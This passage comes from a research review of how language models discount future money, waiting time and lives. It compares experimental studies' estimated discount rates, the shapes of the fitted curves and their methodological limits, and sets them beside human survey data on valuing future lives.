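| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
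| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | not tested | 0.75 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.97 | 0.80 |

Fourteen of the 16 rates lie between 3.8 and 7.5 percent, so these models treated 100 dollars now as equal to between 104 and 108 dollars in a year. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the equivalent was about 112 dollars.

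The competency scores make it unlikely that these rates come from bad arithmetic. When the prompt stated an interest rate, all 15 models tested applied it correctly in at least 94 percent of close cases. Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro before it could be tested. Reliability was 0.80 or higher for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models tended to score better. Random answers would score about 0.5, so a model that scores near 0.8 only roughly follows a single rate. The scores of 0.94 and above, which six models reached, are much more convincing evidence that a model follows one.

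Discount rates show no steady trend from older to newer models. Anthropic's fell from 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus, while Google's newest model had the highest rate of the company's models.

Rates of 4 to 8 percent are close to what a saver might earn on a deposit or hope to earn from shares. A likely explanation is that the models compared each offer with an ordinary investment. That is sensible when advising a user about money, but it is little evidence of how the models weigh the future in itself. The reasons the models gave support this explanation. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose 100 dollars now over 105 dollars in a month, although waiting would have earned more than 58 percent a year. Its stated reasons were that the user might need the cash for an emergency, that the payer might default or the user forget to collect, and that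 five dollars was hardly worth the trouble of tracking.

If these rates applied to lives, one life now would count as much as 45 lives a century from now at GPT-5 mini's rate, and 89,000 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Nothing in the experiment suggests that either model would discount lives at these rates.

Fish and colleagues also checked whether the rates depend on irrelevant details in the prompt. They tested six of the models by adding a user's name to the question, using 36 names that Americans associate with white or African-American women or men. The paper gives the delay as one month in its methods and as one year in its results. Differences between models accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose rate differed between women's and men's names in the direction that surveys of people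 would predict. This is good evidence that the rates do not shift with just any small edit, but a name is a very mild change, and the test does not show that the rates would stay the same with a different currency, role or form of question.

### Naming a sum, and the Kirby questionnaire

Two other studies of recent models used different instruments, and only one of them agrees with *EconEvals*.

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and DeepSeek R1, 14 questions from an international survey about money. The respondent names the sum in one year, and then the sum in ten years, that would be as good as 100 dollars now, rather than choosing from a list. Each model answered 100 times, and the researchers took the median. The models' median answers for one year ranged from 100 to 110 dollars, with 105 in the middle, much like those of the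 models in *EconEvals*. For ten years they ranged from 150 to 310 dollars, which corresponds to rates between 4 and 11 percent a year.

Erdem and Ashok also wrongly conclude that several models have a δ above 1, which would mean that those models value later money more than earlier money. They calculate δ as (X/Y)^(1/9), where X is the sum for one year and Y the sum for ten years. In their table, X is at most 110 and Y at least 150 for every model, so every δ is below 1.

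Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the 27-item Kirby questionnaire to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to two commercial models that their results table labels only as Claude and Gemini. The discount rate, k, was 0.0025 a day for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for the other three. Kirby's comparison group of people had a k of 0.013, so by this measure the models were five to eight times as patient as people. The identical results for three models are only weak evidence that they discount at the same rate, because the questionnaire tests only a few widely spaced values of k. The shared result of 0.0016 is the geometric mean of two neighbouring values, 0.0010 and 0.0025.

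A k of 0.0016 is a daily figure, so under the hyperbolic formula 100 dollars now is equal to 100 × (1 + 0.0016 × 365), or about 158 dollars, in a year. That premium of 58 percent is a rate of 46 percent a year with the continuous compounding that Fish and colleagues use. A chooser with this k would have turned down every six-month, one-year and five-year offer in *EconEvals* and waited only for the two highest one-month offers. The Claude model in the Kirby test was therefore far more patient than people, but its discount rate was about four times that of the least patient Claude model in *EconEvals*.

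The longest delay in the questionnaire is about six months, so the figure for a full year involves some extrapolation. But the conflict also appears within the questionnaire, for example in the choice between 80 dollars today and 85 dollars in 157 days, where waiting pays about 14 percent a year. Someone who discounts at 6 percent a year would wait for the 85 dollars, while someone with a k of 0.0016 would value the later payment at about 68 dollars and take the 80.

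Rios-Sialer and colleagues then used titration on the two Qwen models, and the result reversed. The median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, both higher than the human figure from the questionnaire. The Qwen3-4B estimate is based on 26 of the 27 items. The Qwen3-8B estimate is much weaker because the search found a switching point on only eight items, and the estimate excludes the other 19.

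### Models compared with people

People's measured rates also vary with the method. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2022) pooled results from economic experiments and found an average of 33 percent a year after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to leave out results that look odd. At that rate, 100 dollars now is worth the same as 133 dollars in a year. Kirby's comparison group, whose k was 0.013, would need about 575 dollars in a year to give up 100 dollars now. A questionnaire that makes people look this impatient may well do the same to models, so it is safer to compare models with people on the same questionnaire than to compare rates measured by different methods.

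The table shows the sum paid a year later that models, and people in the same kind of test, treat as equal to 100. It omits Ross and colleagues because they report their k values only in a graph.

| Study | Models | Sum for models | Sum for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh, tokens | GPT-4 | 272 to 321 | below 200 |
| Goli and Singh, US dollars | GPT-4 | 219 | 104 to 130 |
| Erdem and Ashok | seven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | 100 to 110 | about 200 |
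| Fish and colleagues | 16 models from 2024 and 2025 | 104 to 112 | no human group |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Qwen3, Claude, Gemini | 158 to 191 | 575 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, titration | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 757 and 2,181 | no human group |

The human figure for Erdem and Ashok is the median of 53 countries pooled with the seven models, but the models are too few to change it much.

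GPT-4 was less patient than people in both studies that tested it. The newer models were more patient than people whenever researchers gave both the same questions. *EconEvals* had no human participants, but its median discount rate of 5.7 percent is about a sixth of the human average that Matousek and colleagues report.

This last comparison is slightly unfair to people. Participants in experiments choose for themselves, and some have bills to pay that week, whereas the models in *EconEvals* chose for a user they knew nothing about. A better comparison would be with people advising a stranger, but none of these studies includes such a group.

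### Why the studies disagree

The age of the models probably explains much of the gap between rates near 200 percent and rates near 5 percent. Goli and Singh used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 as Ross and colleagues, and both studies found steep discounting, although their amounts, delays and wording had little in common. Fish and colleagues also used quite different methods from Erdem and Ashok, but the two studies agree about the models they share. For instance, GPT-4o has a rate of 6.7 percent in *EconEvals*, which makes 100 dollars now equal to about 107 dollars in a year. That is within the range of 100 to 110 dollars in *Artificial Finance*. If differences in method explained most of the gap, we would expect more disagreement within each pair. Nobody has yet tested this directly by running the old GPT-4 through *EconEvals* or putting Goli and Singh's questions to GPT-5.

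*EconEvals* offers low returns, so its overall estimate cannot go above 20 percent, but this limit did not create the low rates it finds. The models often waited, whereas a model as impatient as GPT-4 would have taken the 100 dollars nearly every time, and its estimated rate would have been at the limit. The models also could not have been influenced by the range of offers, because each question was a separate conversation.

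The role that the prompt assigns seems less important. A model that answers as a survey participant may imitate an ordinary impatient person, while a model that acts for a user may look for the best return. Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce a conversation consistent with this, in which a model had preferred to wait four weeks for 20 cents only once the immediate payment fell to 14 cents. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had no use for money and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making", and it mentioned Laibson's work on discounting. A model's explanation of its own answer is poor evidence of how it produced that answer, but imitation could easily raise a measured rate. It can't account for the whole gap, though, because Erdem and Ashok gave their models questions from a survey of people, with no user to advise, and still got answers near 105 dollars.

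Writing out reasons before answering can also change a model's choices. Ross and colleagues asked for the answer first and the reason second, so the reason could not influence the choice. Goli and Singh asked for the reasoning first in their second GPT-4 experiment, and the discount rate fell by roughly a third, though it was still more than ten times the highest rate in *EconEvals*. In the titration test, written reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-4B, leading it to insist on immediate payment more often.

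The reasons GPT-4 wrote suggest why amounts and delays could change the result. The three main topics Goli and Singh found in them were risk, other uses for the money and urgent needs. Risk took up more of the text as the delay grew. When the return was higher, the model wrote less about other investments and more about urgent needs. A long delay or a high return may therefore bring up different considerations, each with its own effect on the choice, instead of moving the model along one fixed discount curve.

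Small, awkward sums may also make models' choices less orderly. In *EconEvals* the sooner payment is always 100 dollars, so it is easy to see that 106 dollars in a year is a return of 6 percent. The Kirby items use sums such as 31 and 85 dollars and delays such as 157 days, which make the return harder to calculate. *Sparks of Rationality*, in which most models failed to wait more often for better offers, also used small sums and required models to give only their choice. The two sets of results are compatible if models discount in an orderly way only when the return is easy to work out. Repeating *EconEvals* with a sooner payment of 47 dollars would test this.

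The method used to find the switching point can by itself greatly change the measured discount rate. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 in the questionnaire and 0.018 in the titration, a sevenfold difference that is larger than the one between that model and people. A single figure for patience therefore means very little for small models. For the larger recent models, the two studies that asked about 100 dollars agree well, and a rate of around 5 percent a year reasonably describes how they answer that particular question.

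### Models since the end of 2025

The newest models with a discount rate in *EconEvals* are Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude 4.5 Opus, both from November 2025. The Claude and Gemini models in the Kirby test may be newer, but the table does not list their versions. There is only indirect evidence for later models.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between investments paying 20,000 dollars in six months and 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars in ten years. When the question set no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88 percent. Waiting for 100,000 dollars means accepting a return of about 17 percent a year. Even if Claude Opus 4.7 always waited for the two larger sums, it must have waited for the 100,000 dollars about four times in five, so its discount rate for this question was usually below 17 percent. This is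 consistent with the *EconEvals* figures but doesn't make them more precise.

Other recent models gave no usable answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94 percent of the time when it came second and 17 percent of the time when it came first. The average of 55 percent mainly reflects the order of the options, so it is not good evidence that the model was nearly indifferent between them.

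### The price of an hour's wait

Some studies of how models value time do not measure discounting. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to act for a user who had just arrived at an appointment and could get a partial refund by waiting. They varied the refund from 10 cents to 1,000 euros and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time. For an hour's wait, that amount was 0.20 euros for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.82 for DeepSeek V3, 5.32 for GPT-4o, 7.95 for Mixtral 8x22B and 11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

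In a discounting question, only the payment date changes, and the user is free to do anything until the money arrives. In the waiting room, the user gives up an hour that they could have used for something else, and is bored as well. Discounting hardly matters over an hour, because at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, getting 100 dollars an hour late costs less than a tenth of a cent. A model could therefore put a high price on an hour and still be very patient about money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both put relatively high prices on the hour, but their discount rates in *EconEvals* were quite different.

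The prices also changed when the user described the situation in the first person, falling from 11.09 to 6.74 euros for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rising from 0.20 to 1.19 euros for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Several models turned down as much as 1,000 euros for waiting zero minutes, and some explained afterwards that such an offer looked suspicious.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to users in 193 countries, with five newer models and refunds from 1 to 25 dollars. The average price of an hour ranged from about 1 dollar for African users with GLM-5.2 to about 21 dollars for European users with Claude Haiku 4.5. All five models priced Europeans' time highest. The limits on the refund distort some of these averages. With one wording of the prompt, for example, Mistral Large 3 reached the 25-dollar maximum for every country.

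The prices that He and colleagues measured seem to follow what an hour of work earns in the user's country much more closely than how patient people there are. Average income in a country explained more than 80 percent of the variation in prices for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. A national patience score, based on studies of how people in each country choose between earlier and later money, explained less than 30 percent for every model. He and colleagues call what they measured "time preferences", the term economists use for discounting, but these comparisons show that the two are quite different.

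## Whether the discounting is exponential, hyperbolic or inconsistent

A single rate, such as 5 percent a year, fully describes a model's discounting only if the model applies that rate at every delay. To check this, researchers find the model's indifference point at each delay and convert it to a yearly rate.

The form of the discounting matters most when extending the results beyond the delays tested. If a model treats 105 dollars in a year as equal to 100 dollars now, the equivalent amount in a century is about 13,150 dollars under exponential discounting, but only 600 dollars under hyperbolic discounting with k at 0.05 a year.

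### What each answer predicts

If M is the sum after t years that a model treats as equal to 100 dollars now, the implied yearly rate is

ln(M/100)/t

The continuously compounded discount rate implied by a model's indifference points is the same at every delay if the model discounts exponentially, but falls as the delay grows if it discounts hyperbolically. In the hyperbolic case the rate is ln(1 + kt)/t, where t is the delay and k is the hyperbolic discount parameter. If the model is inconsistent, its rates rise and fall without a pattern, or it has no indifference point.

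The yearly rate also falls as the delay gets longer if a chooser discounts exponentially but wants a fixed sum on top for the trouble of waiting. An extra dollar on 100 dollars is a high return over a month but a very low one over five years. The table shows the implied yearly rates for four imaginary choosers.

| Chooser | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 5% a year | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
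| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 a year | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 a day | 319% | 208% | 154% | 59% |
| Exponential, 5% a year, plus 1 dollar for waiting | 16.9% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 5.2% |

A steep hyperbola is easy to recognise, but a shallow one looks almost exponential for the first five years. The fixed cost produces a distinct pattern, with nearly all of the fall between one month and six months.

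The meaning of a flat row also depends on how the yearly rates are calculated. This table uses compound rates, so a flat row indicates exponential discounting. If a study reported simple yearly rates, a flat row would indicate hyperbolic discounting, because the hyperbolic formula is the same as simple interest, in which 100 dollars earns the same number of dollars every year and the interest itself earns no interest.

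### The case for a hyperbola

The best-known evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models have coherent values. They asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's choices to find the indifference point, the delayed sum that the model valued as much as 1,000 dollars now. Dividing 1,000 dollars by that sum gives the weight the model puts on a dollar at that delay. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to these weights and measured each curve's average error.

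For GPT-4o, the hyperbola fitted the weights closely and the exponential fitted them poorly. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Across models, as these scores rose, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. This trend is hard to explain by larger models making fewer random errors, since that should have improved both fits.

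However, Mazeika and colleagues left out of the main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve, and they do not say how many they excluded. The result therefore does not show how common hyperbolic discounting is among language models in general. If most of the excluded models were small, the trend with capability also rests on a few small models that were unusually consistent.

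The choice of multiples may also have affected the shape of the discount curve. The paper gives only their range, and a wide gap just above 1 would make an exponential chooser look hyperbolic. For example, if the next multiple after 1 was 1.5, a model that discounts at 5 percent a year would turn down 1,000 dollars and accept 1,500 at every delay up to five years. The fitted indifference point would then stay near 1,250, which implies an annual rate of 268 percent at one month and 4.5 percent at five years. Finer steps would avoid this, and the full list of multiples would show whether it happened.

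Mazeika and colleagues note that people also discount hyperbolically and that this form gives more weight to distant outcomes, and they infer that larger models place "considerable weight on future value". This does not follow, because the weight on the future depends on k as well as on the shape of the curve, and the paper reports no value of k for any model. A hyperbola does give the distant future more weight than an exponential that starts at the same rate. With k at 0.05 a year, a dollar in a century has a weight of 1/6, compared with 1/148 under an exponential at 5 percent. But a hyperbola that starts steeply can give the distant future less weight than a slow exponential does. With k at 0.01 a day, the same dollar has a weight of 1/366, compared with 0.37 under an exponential at 1 percent a year.

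If anything, the poor fit of the exponential suggests that GPT-4o discounted steeply in this test. Over five years, a hyperbola with k at 0.06 a year never differs by more than 0.01 from an exponential that reaches the same weight at the end, and that gap is too small to make one fit close and the other poor. With k at 1 a year, the gap reaches about 0.2, which is easy to see on a graph. So unless the steps between the multiples created the curve, a clearly better fit for the hyperbola suggests that the model chose even a short wait only for a large premium, which is nearly the opposite of giving the future a great deal of weight.

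All of these choices were about money, so even a well-measured hyperbolic discount curve for money would not show whether the model gives less weight to a life because it is saved later.

### Rates at four delays

Fish and colleagues provide a better test of the shape because they used small steps and published the implied rate for each delay. Their rates compound continuously, so a constant rate across a row of the next table means exponential discounting. They describe searching rates from 0 to 20 percent, but one rate in the table is higher, so they must have used a wider range for single delays.

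| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
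| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

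Under hyperbolic discounting, the discount rate falls as the delay grows. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a rate that falls at every step. Fourteen of the 16 models have a higher rate at one month than at six months, but the rate rises between one year and five years for 12 of them.

Some of these rises are too small to mean much, because the one-year offers went up in steps of a dollar and each step changes the implied rate by about one percentage point. But the rise is more than two points for every Claude model except Claude 4.5 Opus. One possible reason is that these models compare the one-year offers with returns on a savings account and the five-year offers with returns on shares, which are usually higher. Noise may also contribute, since Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reliability scores of only 0.68 and 0.76 at five years.

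GPT-5 is the most orderly model in the table, with a reliability of at least 0.97 at every delay. An exponential curve and a shallow hyperbola fit its choices equally well. Its exponential rates stay between 4.7 and 5.4 percent. The corresponding indifference points of 100.45, 102.63, 104.81 and 127.76 dollars give hyperbolic k values of 0.054, 0.053, 0.048 and 0.056 a year, which are just as steady. Five years is too short to separate the two curves for such a patient model. A 50-year offer would separate them, because an exponential at 5 percent puts the indifference point at about 1,220 dollars and a hyperbola with k at 0.05 puts it at 350.

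Both studies tested GPT-4o. In the data from Fish and colleagues, fitting a hyperbola at each delay gives a k of 0.13 per year at one month, 0.06 or 0.07 at six months and at one year, and 0.07 at five years. No single hyperbola fits these data well, whereas one fitted GPT-4o closely in the earlier test. The sums in the two studies differed by a factor of ten, and Fish and colleagues had the model choose for a user and explain its choice, so the hyperbolic shape may result from how the earlier test posed the question and not be a general property of the model.

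The trend towards hyperbolic discounting in more capable models does not continue here either. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus are far more capable than GPT-4o, but their discount rates are flatter than GPT-4o's.

### A hyperbola or a fixed cost

Gemini 3 Pro Preview looks the most hyperbolic of the models. Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates could come from a fixed cost of waiting, such as the trouble of keeping track of a later payment, and mention hyperbolic discounting as the alternative. The next table uses their figures for a rough comparison of the two explanations. An explanation fits if the numbers in its column are nearly equal.

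| Delay | Indifference point | Yearly rate | Hyperbolic k, per year | Yearly rate after a cost of $1 | Yearly rate after a cost of $1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $102.09 | 24.8% | 0.25 | 13.0% | 8.8% |
| 6 months | $106.40 | 12.4% | 0.13 | 10.5% | 9.9% |
| 1 year | $112.75 | 12.0% | 0.13 | 11.1% | 10.8% |
| 5 years | $156.83 | 9.0% | 0.11 | 8.9% | 8.8% |

An exponential curve doesn't fit, because it requires a constant discount rate and the highest rate is nearly three times the lowest. A hyperbola fits the three longer delays quite well with k at 0.12, but the one-month delay needs a k twice as large. At 0.12, the model should accept 101 dollars after a month, but it required 102.09.

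Subtracting a dollar from each indifference point before calculating the rate lowers the one-month rate from 24.8 to 13.0 percent and hardly changes the five-year rate. Subtracting $1.35 makes both rates 8.8 percent, and the rates at the two delays in between are at most two points higher. A fixed cost of a little over a dollar therefore explains this model's answers better than a hyperbola does.

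The comparison slightly favours the fixed-cost explanation because it has two adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has one. A hyperbola combined with a one-dollar fixed cost also fits, with k between 0.11 and 0.13. Four indifference points are enough to show an extra effect in the first month, but too few to determine which curve describes the rest.

Subtracting a smaller cost, 50 cents, does the same for GPT-4o, giving rates of 6.7, 5.4, 5.2 and 5.9 percent. A fixed cost makes almost no difference over five years, so the Claude models with high rates at both one month and five years need further explanation.

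When Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down 105 dollars in a month, one reason it gave was that five dollars was too little to justify the wait. That reason also fits a fixed cost of waiting, but it comes from a single answer.

Two other explanations predict almost the same numbers as a fixed cost when the sooner payment is 100 dollars. In the beta-delta model, a β of 0.99 takes about one dollar off the value of any delayed payment near that size. So does a 1 percent chance that the payment never arrives, if that chance is the same for every delay. Varying the size of the payments would distinguish a fixed cost from these explanations, because β and the risk of default each reduce a payment by the same percentage whatever its size, while a fixed cost matters less as the payment grows. Suppose a model's choices fit a discount rate of 11 percent a year plus one extra dollar for any wait. Its implied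 one-month rate would be 124 percent a year for a payment of 10 dollars, 23 percent for 100 dollars and 12 percent for 1,000 dollars.

People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. Fish and colleagues tested only a sum of 100 dollars, so we can't tell from their data whether Gemini 3 Pro Preview does the same.

Another useful test would be to reword the offer, describing the later payment as "a return of 5 percent in one month" instead of "105 dollars". A model that took the immediate payment because waiting would gain it only five dollars might then choose to wait, although the delay and the amount are the same. If it did, the steep one-month rate would reflect the small dollar gain rather than the delay.

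The difference also matters for choices that don't involve money. A hyperbolic discounter would discount the first month of delay more steeply than later months whatever was at stake, including lives. A model that subtracts a dollar for administrative trouble has no such reason to place less value on saving lives next month.

### Reversals and irregular choices

The rates above come from models whose choices are orderly enough to give an indifference point. Other studies test directly for inconsistency. An early one, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), tested 20 models for 30 human biases, including hyperbolic discounting. It ran 1,000 tests per bias and set every decision in a management scenario, such as a marketing manager planning a launch.

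Each test contains two versions of a decision that differ in one respect, and the model answers them in separate conversations. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so it runs from −1 to 1. A model that gives the same answer to both versions scores 0, and a model that chooses at random also scores 0 on average.

For hyperbolic discounting, the 20 models scored 0.24 on average, and none scored below 0. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03. Meta's larger Llama models tended to score higher than its smaller ones, from 0.00 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 0.38 for the largest, in line with the trend that Mazeika and colleagues report. But Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 had the highest score of all, 0.80, and the larger WizardLM-2 scored lower than the smaller one (0.02 compared with 0.26).

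These scores show a common tendency among models from 2024, but they are poor evidence of preference reversals. Answers of 4 and 3 on a scale give a score of 0.25, even if both favour the same option. A model that discounts exponentially can also reverse its choice if it subtracts a fixed amount from the value of any delayed payment. Suppose it discounts at 5 percent a year, subtracts one dollar for any delay, and has to choose between 100 dollars now and 101 dollars in a month. It chooses the 100 dollars. If both payments are moved a year later, it subtracts the dollar from both and prefers the 101 dollars. A reversal therefore rules out purely exponential discounting but doesn't prove that the discounting is hyperbolic.

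*Sparks of Rationality* found a more basic kind of disorder. Its authors fitted the probability of waiting with the formula

P = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂p)

where d is the delay, p is the premium (the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one), and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. For a sensible chooser, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium to keep the model equally willing to wait. For Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched on, the relation ran the other way and it needed less compensation for longer delays. Neither an exponential nor a hyperbola with a positive rate can produce that.

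Qwen3-8B had the clearest normal pattern, with or without written reasoning. But switching reasoning on or off changed how much compensation it required, so even this model had no single discount schedule. It also required an additional premium before it reliably chose to wait, similar to the extra compensation that Gemini 3 Pro Preview seems to require.

The formula cannot show which curve a model follows, because it makes the premium at the indifference point rise linearly with delay, as hyperbolic discounting does, and then adds a fixed premium. *Sparks of Rationality* therefore tests only whether a model responds to delay and reward in the right direction. The paper also reports that written reasoning made models more consistent on general tests of rational choice, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The problems with delay remained, so a model can rank its options coherently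 and still handle time badly.

The test may make a patient model look more inconsistent than it is. One set of questions paired 14 sooner amounts with seven delays of a week to 180 days, so each delay appeared with only two sooner amounts for each later payment. The first offer was 11 dollars today or 25 dollars in a week. Most premiums for waiting were so high that a model discounting at 5 percent a year would wait nearly every time, and the fitted slope would depend on a few stray answers. All the models tested were open, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The finding is good evidence that small models often mishandle delay, but it provides little evidence about the larger commercial models in the table of rates.

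### Deadlines and planning

A model's choices can also seem inconsistent because they serve a goal that a discount function leaves out. For example, in some questions in the deadline test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the larger, ten-year payment would arrive too late to be of use.

Without a deadline, a model that discounts at less than about 17 percent a year should always wait. When there is a deadline, a sensible adviser takes the 20,000 dollars offered in six months, even if the later alternative is 500,000. A discount rate fitted to the second answer would be more than 34 percent a year, even though the use of the money has changed and the model's patience has not. Several leading models passed the test, so part of what looks like an unstable discount rate may be a proper response to the user's needs.

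The small Qwen model's choices under a deadline followed the order of the options, which a high or low discount rate cannot explain. An impatient model would have taken the early payment in any order, and a patient model's choice would not have depended on the order either. The model did not connect the deadline to the payment dates.

Failure to plan ahead can look even more like discounting. Suppose an AI agent can stop now and earn 1 point, or carry out six steps and earn 10. If it stops, it may be discounting steeply, keeping only 60 percent of a reward's value for each step of delay, so that the 10 points are worth about half a point to it. Or it may give later points full weight but consider only the next five steps, and so never find the 10 points.

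A researcher can distinguish the steep discounter from the short-sighted planner by raising the reward to 100 points. The discounter now values it at nearly 5 points and continues, while the planner still stops. The researcher can also describe the whole six-step path and its result in the prompt, which helps the planner but gives the discounter no new reason to wait. The remedies also differ, since better search or a written plan would help only the planner.

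Another experiment by Fish and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They gave models 100 attempts to find the best set of equipment to buy within a budget, and told them to explore the options thoroughly. Gemini 1.5 Pro often submitted plans it had already tried. On the easiest version of the task, only 27 percent of its plans were new.

The model may not have realised how many attempts it had left, so the researchers told it that it had 100. In a further test, they also told it that only its best plan would count. Exploration did not consistently increase. When the model was told both things, the share of new plans was 28 percent at the easiest level, fell from 46 to 29 percent at the middle level and rose from 35 to 52 percent at the hardest. Its average scores fell at all three levels, but the differences were not statistically significant.

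Discounting probably does not explain this behaviour, because a good plan earned nothing extra for coming early and Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall discount rate for money was an ordinary 7.4 percent. The cause could be weak planning or difficulty learning from earlier results, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

Observers may misread people's choices in the same way. Newall and Peacey's theory, for example, traces preference reversals to a limited horizon. Questions that offer 100 dollars now or 105 later mostly avoid this difficulty because they state both outcomes and require no search. For the same reason, a low discount rate on such questions is a poor guide to whether a model working on a long project would notice a harm that arises only after many steps.

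## How models weigh future lives, health and future generations

Researchers have to ask about lives directly to learn how someone weighs lives at different dates. Economists were asking the public such questions around 1990. Their surveys suggest how to build a similar test for language models and how easily the wording can distort the result.

### Lives saved now or later

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reports surveys in which interviewers telephoned more than 3,000 American households. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years, and the government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A would save the 100 people now, and Programme B would save the 200 people later. Interviewers then asked a second question, raising the number of future lives saved for respondents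 who had chosen A and lowering it for those who had chosen B.

The table gives the median respondent's answers. The last column, calculated from the second, shows what k would have to be if people discounted lives hyperbolically.

| Delay | Future lives equal to one life now | Implied yearly rate | Hyperbolic k, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 0.26 |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% | 0.20 |
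| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 0.20 |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 0.20 |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% | 0.43 |

The yearly rate falls as the delay grows, so a single exponential does not fit. A hyperbola with k = 0.2 fits well from 10 to 50 years, but it predicts 21 lives at 100 years, less than half the actual figure. Different samples answered for different delays, which may explain some of the unevenness. It can't explain the whole decline, because within the Maryland survey alone the rate fell from 7.4 percent a year over the first 25 years to below 3 percent over the following 75.

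People disagreed strongly around these medians. Forty-seven percent preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 lives a century from now. At every delay, about 10 percent preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

Cropper and colleagues also offered people 10,000 dollars now or a larger sum in five or ten years. Over five years, the median discount rate was 20 percent for money, close to the 16.8 percent for lives, and people who always took the money immediately also discounted lives more steeply. So people's choices about money are somewhat informative about their choices between lives. But the comparison extends only to ten years, and the reasons people gave suggest that many were answering a question about what the world will be like in the future.

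The survey of Washington households asked about delays of 25, 50 and 100 years. Among people who always chose the present programme, about 31 percent said that technological progress would provide other ways to save people later, and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain. Nearly half therefore gave a reason other than valuing a later life less. Another 32 percent said that one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that people who mentioned technology may not have answered the intended question.

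Older people discounted future lives more steeply, as did parents of children under 18 when the delay was 25 years or more, perhaps because they wanted their children protected before they grew up. A language model has no age or family, so it would be a mistake to treat its answers as those of an average respondent without asking whose situation they reflect.

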